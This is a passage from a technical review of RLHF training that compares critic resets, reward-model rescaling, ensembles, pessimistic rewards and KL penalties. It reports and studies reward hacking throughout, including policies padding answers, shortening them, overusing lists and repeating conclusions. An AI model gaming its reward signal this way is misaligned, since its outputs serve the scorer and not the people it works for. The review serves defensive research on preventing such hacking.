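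Even a constant error in the critic's predictions affects answer length. If every prediction is too high by $c$, the advantage changes by $-c\lambda^{n-1}$. The change is largest for the token that ends the answer and close to zero for tokens far from the end. Stopping therefore looks worse than it should, and the policy learns to write longer answers. If the predictions are too low, it learns to write shorter ones.

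The bias can still be worth accepting when the critic is good. Yuan and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, using a critic they had trained in advance. On problems from AIME, an American contest, accuracy was 29.4% with $\lambda = 1$ for the policy, 41.9% with 0.99, 41.3% with 0.95 and 34.3% with 0.9. The less noisy estimate at 0.99 raised accuracy by about 12 points, but such a gain depends on the critic's errors being small.

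### A new critic learns the same scores

Suppose a reward model gives padded answers a score of 3 and concise ones a score of 1, and the policy writes equal numbers of each. A well-trained critic predicts 2, so padded answers get an advantage of 1 and concise ones get −1. If developers reset that critic and retrain it on the same policy's answers, it will again predict 2, so training will push the policy toward padding just as strongly as before.

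Improving the critic doesn't necessarily improve the policy. In trial runs with a 27-billion-parameter model for *T1*, a higher critic learning rate made the critic useful by step 30 instead of step 50, but the policy's reward stayed flat. The researchers then focused on the tasks and the reward, since a critic can't reveal partial progress that the reward ignores.

Some errors also return when a critic is retrained from scratch. PPO critics had been about as accurate as chance at predicting whether an answer was getting better or worse. *TPPO* compared critic designs by training them on answers from a fixed policy, and standard critics still got the direction right only 50.5% of the time. A critic that builds each prediction by adding to its previous ones reached 52.7%, a small improvement that retraining alone did not produce.

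Ackermann and colleagues ran the most direct test of a critic reset in RLHF. They reset the critic and its optimiser together, without adding labels or changing the reward model, and the win rate barely changed.

A critic reset could still appear to reduce reward hacking if the new critic's noise slows the policy's learning, because the policy would then have exploited the reward model less after the same number of steps. Researchers can rule out this explanation by comparing runs at equal KL divergence from the starting policy.

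Correcting the reward model works more directly. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), on a family of open language models, describes three rounds of RLHF. After each round, the developers looked for hacking patterns and built preference pairs from the answers of early and late policies to correct the reward model. They found that 20 to 100 pairs were enough to largely prevent a given pattern. Because these pairs were new data, the result doesn't show whether resetting weights would help, but it does support making the repair in the reward model, where the problem arose.

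### When a new reward model makes the critic wrong

Replacing the reward model gives developers a real reason to do something about the critic. Because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score differences, it stays the same if the new reward model's scores are

$$r_{\text{new}}(x,y) = r_{\text{old}}(x,y) + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ can be any number and can differ from prompt to prompt. The labels do constrain the spread of the scores, but loosely. If a reward model already ranks every training pair correctly, larger gaps always lower the loss, so the spread depends on how long it trains and how strongly developers penalise large weights.

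Take a prompt with two equally likely answers, a good one and a weaker one:

| | Old reward model | New reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the good answer | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Score of the weaker answer | 1.0 | −2.5 |
| Predicted chance that people prefer the good answer | 73% | 82% |
| Old critic's prediction | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Advantage of the good answer | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| Advantage of the weaker answer | −0.5 | −4.0 |

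The new reward model is more confident in the correct ranking, but the old critic's estimates are now 3.25 points too high, so PPO will discourage both answers. At $\lambda = 1$, the critic's error only adds noise on average, and many implementations remove any part of it that is the same for every prompt. *Tulu 3* (2024), for example, subtracts the batch average from the advantages and divides by their standard deviation.

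At $\lambda = 0.95$, that subtraction isn't enough, because the error in the advantage varies with the distance to the end of the answer. Suppose the policy can stop now or write 50 more tokens. The critic's error lowers the advantage of stopping by 3.25 and that of continuing by only 0.25. This favors continuing by 3 points, which is twice the real difference between the two answers. A developer who sees the answers grow longer might blame the new reward model, even though the old critic caused the length bias.

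The simplest remedy is to put both reward models on the same scale. Ziegler and colleagues did this at each retraining, using answers from the original language model. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) describes similarly shifting the scores so that the SFT model's answers average zero. If the change in scores differs from prompt to prompt, a single shift can't correct it, but subtracting the score of a fixed reference answer to each prompt would.

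Other implementations rescale the rewards during PPO. According to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), most open-source versions subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation before computing advantages and critic targets. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) also clips the result:

$$\tilde r = \operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{r - \bar r}{\sigma_r},\, -\delta,\, \delta\right).$$

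Its recommended recipe computes the mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$ from past batches. When the reward model changes, these statistics still reflect the old model's scores, so developers should clear them too.

InternLM2's developers built the remedy into the reward model. They added a penalty to its training loss that keeps every score $r$ between −5 and 5:

$$L_{\text{penalty}} = -\big(\log(r+5) + \log(5-r)\big).$$

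They wanted to avoid retuning PPO for each new reward model. The penalty has a weight of only 0.02, but the preference loss doesn't depend on the overall level of the scores, so even a weak penalty should eventually centre each pair around zero.

If the new scores are roughly $a$ times the old ones plus a constant $b$, developers can also fix most of the critic's error without any training by changing its head to output $aV + b$. This correction is only approximate in a run with a KL penalty, because the critic predicts the penalty too and the penalty hasn't changed. Developers can reduce the remaining error by training the critic on the new scores while the policy stays frozen.

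### Where a new critic starts

Developers who reset the critic have to choose its new weights. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, lists the options as a copy of the reward model, the SFT model with a new random head, or a fully random network. A fully random network is less common because it makes RLHF take longer to converge.

Results are mixed on how much the choice between the first two starting points matters. InternLM2's developers compared them, training the critic for 50 iterations before they began updating the policy. The critic that started from the reward model had larger errors at first, but after about 20 iterations its errors were consistently lower, and the policy earned higher rewards. In preliminary tests, *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework that simulates human feedback, also got much higher rewards by starting the critic from the reward model.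 *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) recommends this too, partly because it improves the policy's first updates. But in *Secrets of RLHF*, a 7-billion-parameter model reached similar results from either starting point.

The *InternLM2 Technical Report* and *AlpacaFarm* compare ways of initializing the critic by the reward the policy earned. That reward also rises during reward hacking, so neither comparison can show that one initialization leads to less hacking.

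A reward model is also an imperfect starting point for a critic because it learns to score finished answers, while a critic has to predict the outcome from unfinished ones. Yuan and colleagues found that a critic copied from a reward model gave low values to the early parts of answers, apparently because they looked incomplete. Early tokens then got advantages that were too high, and the policy's answers became much shorter. The bias formula also predicts shorter answers, since values that are too low for unfinished answers make continuing look worse than stopping. The reward in these runs came from a rule-based answer checker that was unlikely to favor short answers, so the critic caused the shortening.

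Resetting the critic to a copy of the reward model would therefore bring this error back, even if the old critic had already corrected it.

A new random head causes a different problem. For a linear head with weights $w$, features $h$ and prediction error $e$, the gradients are

$$\nabla_w = e\,h, \qquad \nabla_h = e\,w.$$

The backbone's gradient is proportional to the new head's weights, which start small, while the head's own gradient is proportional to the features, which can be large. Shen and colleagues found that in a model with 35 billion parameters, the new head's 2,048 weights accounted for over 99% of the squared gradient norm during the first ten updates. Resetting the head therefore changes the backbone very little at first, so any errors in the backbone's features remain.

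Gradient clipping makes this worse. Developers often shrink the whole gradient when its length exceeds 1, so a large head gradient also shrinks the backbone's share. This limit affected 99.7% of the critic's updates. When Shen and colleagues raised it to 10, it affected only 12.5%, but the final prediction error was about the same. Starting the head with smaller weights lowered the average early loss from 0.72 to 0.45 but the final loss only from 0.24 to 0.21, so enough training mostly made up for a poor start.

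*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) points to the same conclusion. Its critic writes out its reasoning before giving a value, and usually goes through supervised fine-tuning before learning from outcomes. Skipping supervised fine-tuning raised the final error only from 0.051 to 0.056.

### Training the critic before the policy moves

Researchers usually judge a critic by its explained variance,

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}[R - V]}{\operatorname{Var}[R]}.$$

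A critic's explained variance is 1 if its predictions are perfect and 0 if it always makes the same prediction. Below zero, using the critic adds more noise than it removes. In an early run for *T1*, a critic that started without a warm-up scored −33.6, meaning the variance of its errors was almost 35 times that of the rewards. Its score was negative for 30 of the 58 recorded steps. In the main run, the critic had already trained for one pass through a set of tasks, and its score never went negative and settled between 0.71 and 0.86. The two runs also used different rewards and tasks, so the warm-up may not explain the whole gap.

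The main run is also a rare example of carrying a critic over to a new reward. The warm-up tasks could only be rewarded as pass or fail, while the main run gave credit for each check an answer passed. The developers kept the critic's weights, cleared its optimiser state and needed only two rounds of recalibration. Both rewards mostly lay between 0 and 1, so this change was easier than replacing a reward model would be in many cases.

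Explained variance can fail to show that a critic is outdated. It doesn't depend on the critic's average error, so it stays the same if the critic's predictions are all three points too high. After replacing a reward model, developers should also check the critic's average error.

A critic's average prediction is usually quick to correct. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a new critic head. The critic's average prediction rose from −5.5 to the right level within about 20 steps, and the policy was frozen for the first 30. Explained variance rose much more slowly, from −32 at the start to about 0.55 after 800 steps. Yuan and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Error fell quickly as the predictions reached the right range, then more slowly as the critic learned which tokens helped. A short warm-up after a change of reward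 model can therefore correct the average, but a full reset also discards what the critic has learned about which tokens help, which takes longer to learn.

In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, ordinary PPO, with a critic copied from a reward model, scored 5.6% on AIME, while the version with a pretrained critic scored 29.4%. Using a separate $\lambda$ for the policy raised this to 41.9%. After 100 steps of policy training, accuracy rose from 20.6% with 50 steps of critic pretraining to 30.1% with 100, then fell to 25.1% with 150, perhaps because the critic began to overfit. *Secrets of RLHF* also found that pretraining the critic made early training steadier, and *OpenRLHF* (2024), a popular training library, freezes the policy at the start for the same reason.

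Critics can also learn from saved answers by other policies. Shen and colleagues pretrained one critic on answers from policies of different strengths and another only on answers from the initial policy. Only 5.0% of the initial policy's answers over 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 61.8% of a later policy's. The critic with the broader data made better predictions early in training, and the policy trained with it performed better at the end, although the two critics also had different amounts of data. Developers who reset a critic could therefore keep answers from throughout the run and rescore them with the current reward model. These answers would partly replace the buffer that game-playing agents use to recover after a reset.

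Some instability that looks like a critic problem comes from the policy's updates. In a review of 74 of their own runs, Li and colleagues found that 23 of the 29 that updated the policy several times per batch became unstable, compared with 8 of the 45 that updated it once. The runs also differed in other ways, including the reward, so the number of updates may not explain the whole difference. Still, making fewer policy updates per batch is an easier first step than resetting the critic.

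### When the critic supplies the reward

Critic errors matter far more when the policy trains directly on the critic's predictions. Li and colleagues tested this by training a critic on about 563,000 answers that a rule-based checker had marked right or wrong. They then froze the critic and used its prediction at the end of each answer as the reward, with no further marking.

The critic rated long answers lower than short ones to the same problem, even when both were right or both were wrong. A policy trained on the raw predictions exploited this by making its answers 73% shorter within 100 steps, and its accuracy on held-out problems fell by 17 points.

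The researchers then corrected the predictions for length. In the version they settled on, they also turned the corrected prediction into a pass or fail:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \mathbf{1}\big[V(x,y) - b(\ell) > \tau\big],$$

where $b(\ell)$ is the correction for an answer of length $\ell$ and $\tau$ is a threshold. The table shows accuracy on the 2026 AIME, where the starting policy scored 21.2%.

| Reward | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy | Answer length |
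|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker (ordinary PPO) | 25.0% | 21.7% | About the same |
| Critic's prediction, no correction | 23.8% | 17.1% | 35% shorter |
| Critic's prediction, corrected for length | 29.2% | 16.2% | 34% longer |
| Pass or fail, corrected for length (three runs) | 25.7% | 21.2% | Within 13% of the start |

With the corrected prediction as its reward, the policy briefly did better than ordinary PPO, then lost all of the gain. By the end, each answer repeated its conclusion about 68 times, up from about two. The pass-or-fail version removed most of the incentive to keep raising the prediction, because raising it further above the threshold added no reward. Even so, the share of answers that passed grew to about five percentage points above the share that were correct.

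The critic here is in effect a reward model, and its stale errors change what the policy learns. Resetting it might therefore help, but only if the critic then trains on new outcomes. Li and colleagues never reset or retrained the frozen critic. They tried using the answer checker for a random half of the answers, which cut the excess of passed answers to 1.3 points overall.

Replacing the critic would also require a new threshold. Between steps 200 and 300 of its training, the critic got slightly better at ranking answers, but the scale of its scores changed, and the best threshold moved from 0.46 to 1.08. With the threshold fixed at about 0.52, the reward got worse, and the share of passing answers that were correct fell from 80% to 54%.

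### Methods without a critic

Many developers now avoid these problems by leaving the critic out. *PS-PPO* (2026) gives the usual reasons, which are the memory and computing time that a critic needs and the instability that its errors can cause. GRPO, the best known of these methods, calculates advantages within a group of answers to the same prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where the group's average reward is $\mu$ and its rewards have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. In the example of the good and weaker answers, the advantages are 1 and −1 under both reward models. A new reward model can change the level and spread of its scores for each prompt, and GRPO adjusts at once. But GRPO gives a policy the same incentive to exploit an overrated answer, so reward hacking remains.

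The critic may still be worth the extra computation for long tasks. In GRPO, a group in which every answer gets the same reward provides no learning signal, and every token in an answer gets the same advantage. Shen and colleagues compared a well-trained critic with a modern version of GRPO on a 35-billion-parameter model. The critic raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 76.4 to 80.5, but each policy update took 27% to 40% longer across their experiments.

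## How do resets compare with ensembles?

The evidence that ensembles protect against reward hacking is better than the evidence for resets. An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and can lower the score when they disagree. A reset swaps one reward model for another, so the policy still trains against one model's errors at a time. Neither method removes errors that all the models share, and reward models built from the same pretrained checkpoint share many. Ensembles usually take more compute, though, because every member has to score every answer.

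### How disagreement protects the policy

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining the scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$ from $k$ reward models:

$$\text{mean: } \bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i, \qquad \text{minimum: } \min_i r_i, \qquad \text{variance penalty: } \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2.$$

Suppose five models score an ordinary answer and a padded one. They were trained on many answers like the first but none like the second, so their scores are similar for the ordinary answer but differ for the padded one. The last column uses $\lambda = 0.5$.

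| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.0, 1.9, 2.1, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Padded | 6.0, 2.0, 1.0, 1.0, 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

A policy trained on the first model alone would learn to pad, because padding adds four points to its score. Taking the mean reduces that gain to half a point, and under the other two rules padding lowers the score.

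Now suppose developers have only the first model and reset it. The new model might resemble any of the other four, and two of those still rank the padded answer above the ordinary one, while the other two rank it below. The developers also see only one score per answer, so they can't tell from it that the padded answer's score is a guess.

The difference is easier to see if each score has three parts:

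$$r_i(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(x,y) + e_i(x,y).$$

Suppose reward model $i$ gives an answer the score $r^* + b + e_i$, where $r^*$ is the true quality, $b$ is the error that every model shares, and $e_i$ is the error that depends on model $i$'s random start. If the $e_i$ are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, averaging $k$ models reduces that variance to $\sigma^2/k$. A reset keeps $b$ and draws a new $e_i$ with the full variance $\sigma^2$, so any improvement may last only until the policy finds the answers that the new model overrates.

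### What ensembles achieved

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to supply labels and evaluate the results. In the main experiments, they trained an ensemble of five 44-million-parameter reward models on the same 46,000 prompts, varying only the random initialization of their heads and the order of the data. Retraining a reward model from its starting checkpoint on the same labels changes only those two things, so each ensemble member also shows what a reset would produce.

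Their first test was best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ answers from the policy. With $n$ up to 12,500, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single member. When they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement, the gain reached about 75%. With these noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to over-optimisation, but taking the minimum or penalising variance did not.

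Under PPO, taking the minimum reward across the ensemble or penalising variance between its members reduced over-optimisation but didn't stop it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, stopping it required a KL penalty of 0.2, which hurt performance considerably. Ensembles of four or five reward models were enough, and the gains held for larger reward models and larger datasets.

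Variance among the ensemble's members also showed when the policy was producing unfamiliar answers. When PPO trained on the mean score, this variance grew almost threefold with clean labels and about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. With the variance penalty and noisy labels, it grew by only about 20%. Developers who use resets could get a rough version of this signal by saving the old reward model and scoring the same answers with the old and new models. Large disagreements would show which answers most need new labels.

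Bradley-Terry scores include an arbitrary constant that can differ between reward models. This difference can make a critic's estimates wrong after a reward-model reset, and it also makes the minimum score across an ensemble meaningless. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) made the scores comparable by adding a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

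### Why shared pretraining limits both methods

Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much the pretrained checkpoint matters. They pretrained five copies of T5, a language model, at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data, which gave 25 reward models per size. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, models of the same size were almost equally accurate.

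The differences appeared under optimisation. Each reward model chose its favourite from 64 summaries, and the other models scored that choice.

| Reward model size | Score from the model that chose | Average score, same pretraining | Average score, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 |
| 770 million | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
| 3 billion | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

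A reward model with 3 billion parameters scored the summary it picked 0.53 points higher than models with different pretraining did, but only 0.25 points higher than models with the same pretraining did. Models with the same pretraining therefore revealed slightly under half of the overrating, and less than a third at the two smaller sizes. Two models with the same pretraining also picked the same summary out of 64 43% to 59% of the time, compared with 26% to 30% for models with different pretraining. A reward model that developers reset to the same checkpoint would probably keep much of the old model's overrating too.

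Ensembles did better when their members had different pretraining. With the 3-billion-parameter models and best-of-64 sampling, summaries chosen using a single reward model beat the SFT model's summaries 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90.0% for one with different pretraining. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged the summaries, so it may have missed some errors that it shared with the smaller models.

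Even the more varied ensembles failed to prevent five kinds of reward hacking:

- On a chat task, about 8% of the answers in the preference data contained lists. After RLHF, the figure was roughly 50%.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest passage that a Reddit summary copied from its source also doubled.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became much shorter.
- The same news summaries left out more of the numbers.

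The ensemble members agreed on these answers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy had moved so far from the training data that all the models extrapolated in the same wrong direction. A variance penalty has no effect in that case, and a reset to any of these checkpoints would have produced a model with the same preference.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a version of this result. As an ensemble grows, the policy trained on its mean approaches the optimal policy for the members' average reward. If the members share a bias that remains in that average, adding more of them makes the policy converge to the optimum for the biased reward.

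Shared weaknesses may also be common in newer reward models. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open models with 0.6 billion to 20 billion parameters on pairs of good and hacked answers. Each model's average rate of preferring the good answer was between 67.5% and 84.1%, but every model had at least one weak category. In the "hedge stripping" category, two models built on Llama chose the good answer only 21% and 40% of the time. Neither averaging two such models nor restarting one of them on the same labels would fix the error.

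Developers could restart the reward model from a different pretrained model instead. That should change more of its errors, and it need not involve new pretraining because several developers have released open models. The new base brings its own biases, as Christian and colleagues found with Llama and Gemma. An ensemble of reward models built on both bases would at least reveal where they disagree.

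### Ensembles that cost less to run

A full ensemble multiplies the compute needed for scoring, so researchers have tried to keep its benefits in a single network. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained model and averaged their weights to get one model that scores each answer once. They report that in summarisation experiments, a policy trained with the averaged model beat one trained with a single unaveraged reward model 79.4% of the time.

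Weight averaging works because models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint tend to stay close enough in weight space that the points between them are also good models. It therefore depends on the shared pretraining that makes ensembles less varied. It also produces only one score, so developers can't measure how much the models disagree.

Another option is to put several heads on one backbone. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three linear heads on a shared backbone with three complete reward models of 1.3 billion parameters each. Under PPO, both ensembles reached similar gold scores and avoided much of the over-optimisation seen with a single model. Extra heads add almost no compute to scoring, but every head inherits the backbone's errors, as a freshly reset head would.

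### Pessimistic rewards in 2025 and 2026

More recent methods try to make a single reward model cautious. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start from an ordinary trained reward model and continue training it to minimise

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y_{\text{best}})] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,y_{\text{ref}})]\Big) + c\,L(r).$$

Here $y_{\text{best}}$ is the answer that the reward model ranks highest out of 64, $y_{\text{ref}}$ is an answer from a reference policy, $L(r)$ is the loss on the saved preference pairs, and $c$ is the weight on that loss. The first part lowers the scores of the answers the model ranks highest. The second part stops it from lowering scores that the human labels support. The method, called PET, uses no new labels and no reset.

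The researchers then trained a one-billion-parameter policy with PPO to summarise Reddit posts. The table shows how often a larger language model preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones.

| Reward model | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without a KL penalty, the policy badly exploited the ordinary reward model but not the pessimistic one. However, the best results for the two models were almost equal, so on this task pessimism could replace the KL penalty but did not clearly improve on it. Still, a targeted change to the training loss was enough to produce a much safer reward model from the existing weights.

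Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave the reward model alone and change how much the policy learns from each answer. Their method, SignCert-PO, asks how far the reward model's head would have to move before an answer's advantage changed sign. With a linear head, the distance for answer $j$ is

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert},$$

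where $A_j$ is the answer's score minus the average for its group, $h_j$ holds its features and $\bar h$ is the group's average features. The method then multiplies the answer's advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ sets the degree of caution.

Suppose two answers both score 0.5 above average, but the first has features 0.5 away from the group's average and the second has features 2 away. Dividing 0.5 by each of these gives distances of 1 and 0.25. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the first answer keeps 80% of its advantage and the second keeps 20%. The second answer's high score depends much more on the exact head weights, so a new head would be more likely to score it below average. SignCert-PO can therefore identify some of the scores that a head reset might change, without a reset.

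Ono and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training and with an ensemble with a variance penalty. A gold model, or GPT-4.1 nano for the larger policies, judged the answers against human-written references.

| Task and policy | Ordinary training | Ensemble | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
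| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen 3B | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

The ensemble did worse than ordinary training on all four summarisation tests, a very different result from Coste and colleagues'. But it had only three members, and Ono and colleagues made each one smaller to limit the total size. Replacing one good reward model with several weak ones may lose more accuracy than the ensemble gains. That can't be the whole explanation, because larger members did not help with Pythia 1B. Four of the six ensemble results also come from a single seed.

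SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty. With a very small one, the gold score collapsed as it did in ordinary training. The researchers also chose every method's settings by the gold win rate, which developers can't measure as easily in a real project.

Some methods guard against reward hacking only when choosing among finished answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) replaces best-of-n with a method that picks at random but favours high scores. With a well-chosen setting, true quality rose to the same peak as with ordinary best-of-n and then stayed nearly level. Reward hacking was worse when the reward model had trained on fewer or noisier labels, and resetting the model would not add labels or make them less noisy.

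### Combining ensembles with resets

The best evidence on combining resets with ensembles comes from game-playing agents. *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) trains several complete agents on one shared replay buffer and resets them in turn. At each step, every agent proposes an action. The critic that has gone longest without a reset rates the proposals, and the system usually picks one with a high rating. A newly reset agent's proposal is therefore rarely chosen until the agent has relearned something.

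Staggering resets across an ensemble of agents addresses a serious drawback of plain resets. On a task where a simulated humanoid has to run, each reset of a single agent returned its performance to the untrained level, and it had to relearn the task from the buffer. With two agents and staggered resets, performance did not drop significantly. In tasks with safety limits, plain resets also made the agent break those limits far more often during training, because each reset erased what it had learned to avoid. Staggered resets led to many fewer violations and higher returns.

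*AltNet* uses two agents that swap roles. One acts while the other learns from the shared experience. At fixed intervals, AltNet resets the active agent and the other takes over, so a reset agent always trains for a full interval before it acts again. In tests at one update per step, the reset deep ensemble still had sharp drops in performance, while AltNet avoided them.

| Benchmark and updates per step | No resets | Plain resets | Reset deep ensemble | AltNet |
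|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, 1 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.99 | not tested |
| Atari, 2 | 1.20 | 1.06 | 1.38 | not tested |
| Atari, 4 | 1.07 | 1.35 | 1.42 | not tested |
| Simulated control, 1 | 430 | 467 | 510 | 543 |
| Simulated control, 4 | 409 | 565 | 585 | 617 |

The Atari rows come from Kim and colleagues and show scores relative to an agent without resets at one update per step. The control rows come from *AltNet* and show the average return over all of training, including the drops after resets. AltNet's lead over the reset deep ensemble is uncertain because only two of the eight individual comparisons were statistically clear.

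The resets still mattered in both designs. Kim and colleagues' ensemble did worse without them, especially on a maze task that required a lot of exploration. *AltNet* reports that performance declined when resetting stopped partway through training, and also when the replay buffer was cut from a million steps to 400,000. But at one update per step on Atari, even the hybrid was no better than an ordinary agent.

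*AltNet* also tests PPO, which has no replay buffer. AltNet's inactive agent instead learned from the active agent's latest attempts. On a simulated four-legged robot, ordinary PPO improved and then deteriorated, and plain resets made performance collapse. AltNet reached almost twice the return of ordinary PPO and kept it for the rest of the ten million steps.

An RLHF critic could use the same arrangement. Developers would train a fresh critic on the policy's current answers while the old one continued to supply the advantages, then switch once the new critic predicted rewards better. This should be easier than in *AltNet*, because a critic doesn't write answers. The policy wouldn't have to pause while the new critic warmed up, but developers would have to train two critics for a time. Nobody has reported testing this on a language model.

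Developers don't need a second reward model to avoid a drop in performance after a reset, since they can finish retraining the new one before they use it. They could still stagger resets in an ensemble by retraining one of five members on each new batch of labels. Suppose all five score a padded answer at 3, and new labels teach the retrained member to score it at 0. The mean falls only to 2.4, while the minimum falls to 0 at once. The minimum would fall just as quickly if the retrained member underrated a good answer. In the closest experiments, Wolf and colleagues combined reward models from successive rounds, and both the mean and the minimum worked well with larger reward models.

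### What each method costs

To illustrate the difference in compute, suppose the policy writes a million answers during training and the reward model learns from 50,000 labelled pairs. Scoring an answer takes one forward pass. Training on an answer takes about as much compute as three forward passes, because computing the gradients takes roughly twice as much work as scoring.

Scoring a million answers with an ensemble of five models instead of one adds 4 million passes, and training the four extra members at the start adds another 1.2 million. With resets, each retraining covers 100,000 answers at three passes each, so five retrainings add 1.5 million passes.

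| Method | Extra scoring | Extra training | Total extra passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-member ensemble | 4.0 million | 1.2 million | 5.2 million |
| One model, retrained five times | none | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |
| Five models with averaged weights | none | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Five heads on one backbone | almost none | almost none | almost none |
| Five-member ensemble, five staggered restarts | 4.0 million | 2.7 million | 6.7 million |

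The full ensemble uses over three times as much compute as the retrainings. However, retraining uses more after 18 restarts, or after seven if each model goes through its labels five times, as in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. Five retrainings also use more compute than a five-member ensemble when the policy generates fewer than 75,000 answers. Averaged weights and shared backbones use less compute than five retrainings in all these cases.

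Developers can also train an ensemble only to monitor the policy. The policy would still train on one reward model, and developers could collect more labels or stop training when disagreement among the models rises. Beyond the compute needed to train four extra models, scoring a sample of 10,000 answers with them takes only 40,000 forward passes.

If each of five restarts uses 10,000 new comparisons, people have to label 50,000 pairs, which may well cost more than all the computing. Those labels can correct errors that the reward models share, but an ensemble could learn from them too. Each new reward model may also require a critic warm-up. At 50 batches of 512 answers, five warm-ups add only 128,000 scoring passes, but the policy has to write all those answers without learning from them. An ensemble that stays fixed throughout the run avoids this delay because the scale of its scores doesn't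 change.

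## How do resets compare with KL penalties and with resetting the policy?

A KL penalty limits how far the policy can move from a reference policy to exploit the reward model's errors, but it leaves those errors in place. Retraining the reward model can change the errors but doesn't limit the policy. Developers can use both at once, as Ziegler's and Wolf's teams did. They can also reset the policy's own weights or move the KL reference. Of the resets tried on language models, moving the KL reference has the strongest results when scored by a gold reward model, but it can also make hacked behaviour harder to undo.

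### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the penalised objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The policy that maximises it has a standard form, which *GARDO* (2025) uses to analyse reward hacking in image generators:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

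where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this equation for $r$ and put the result into the objective, which becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The odds between two answers are then

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

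In the quality-length example, the reward model wrongly scored the padded answer 1.5 points above the concise one. If these are the only two answers and the reference policy pads 10% of the time, then with $\beta = 0.5$ the odds of padding rise from 1:9 to about 2.2:1, so the best policy pads 69% of the time.

### Shrinking the reward head is a stronger KL penalty

Now suppose developers multiply the weights of a linear reward head by $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, and don't retrain it. Every score difference shrinks by the same factor, and the objective becomes

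$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta D_{\text{KL}} = \lambda\left(\mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{\beta}{\lambda}\,D_{\text{KL}}\right).$$

Multiplying an objective by a positive number doesn't move its maximum, so shrinking the head by $\lambda$ has the same effect as raising the penalty from $\beta$ to $\beta/\lambda$. Training should also follow nearly the same path, because Adam is insensitive to the scale of the loss, as Gao and colleagues point out.

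In the example, halving the head cuts the lead to 0.75 points, and the best policy then pads 33% of the time. Doubling $\beta$ to 1 instead gives the same 33%. With the halved head, the reward model still ranks the padded answer first, so best-of-n sampling would choose the same answers as before. Halving the head also shrinks correct leads, so if the 1.5 points had belonged to a better answer, the policy would now write that answer less often.

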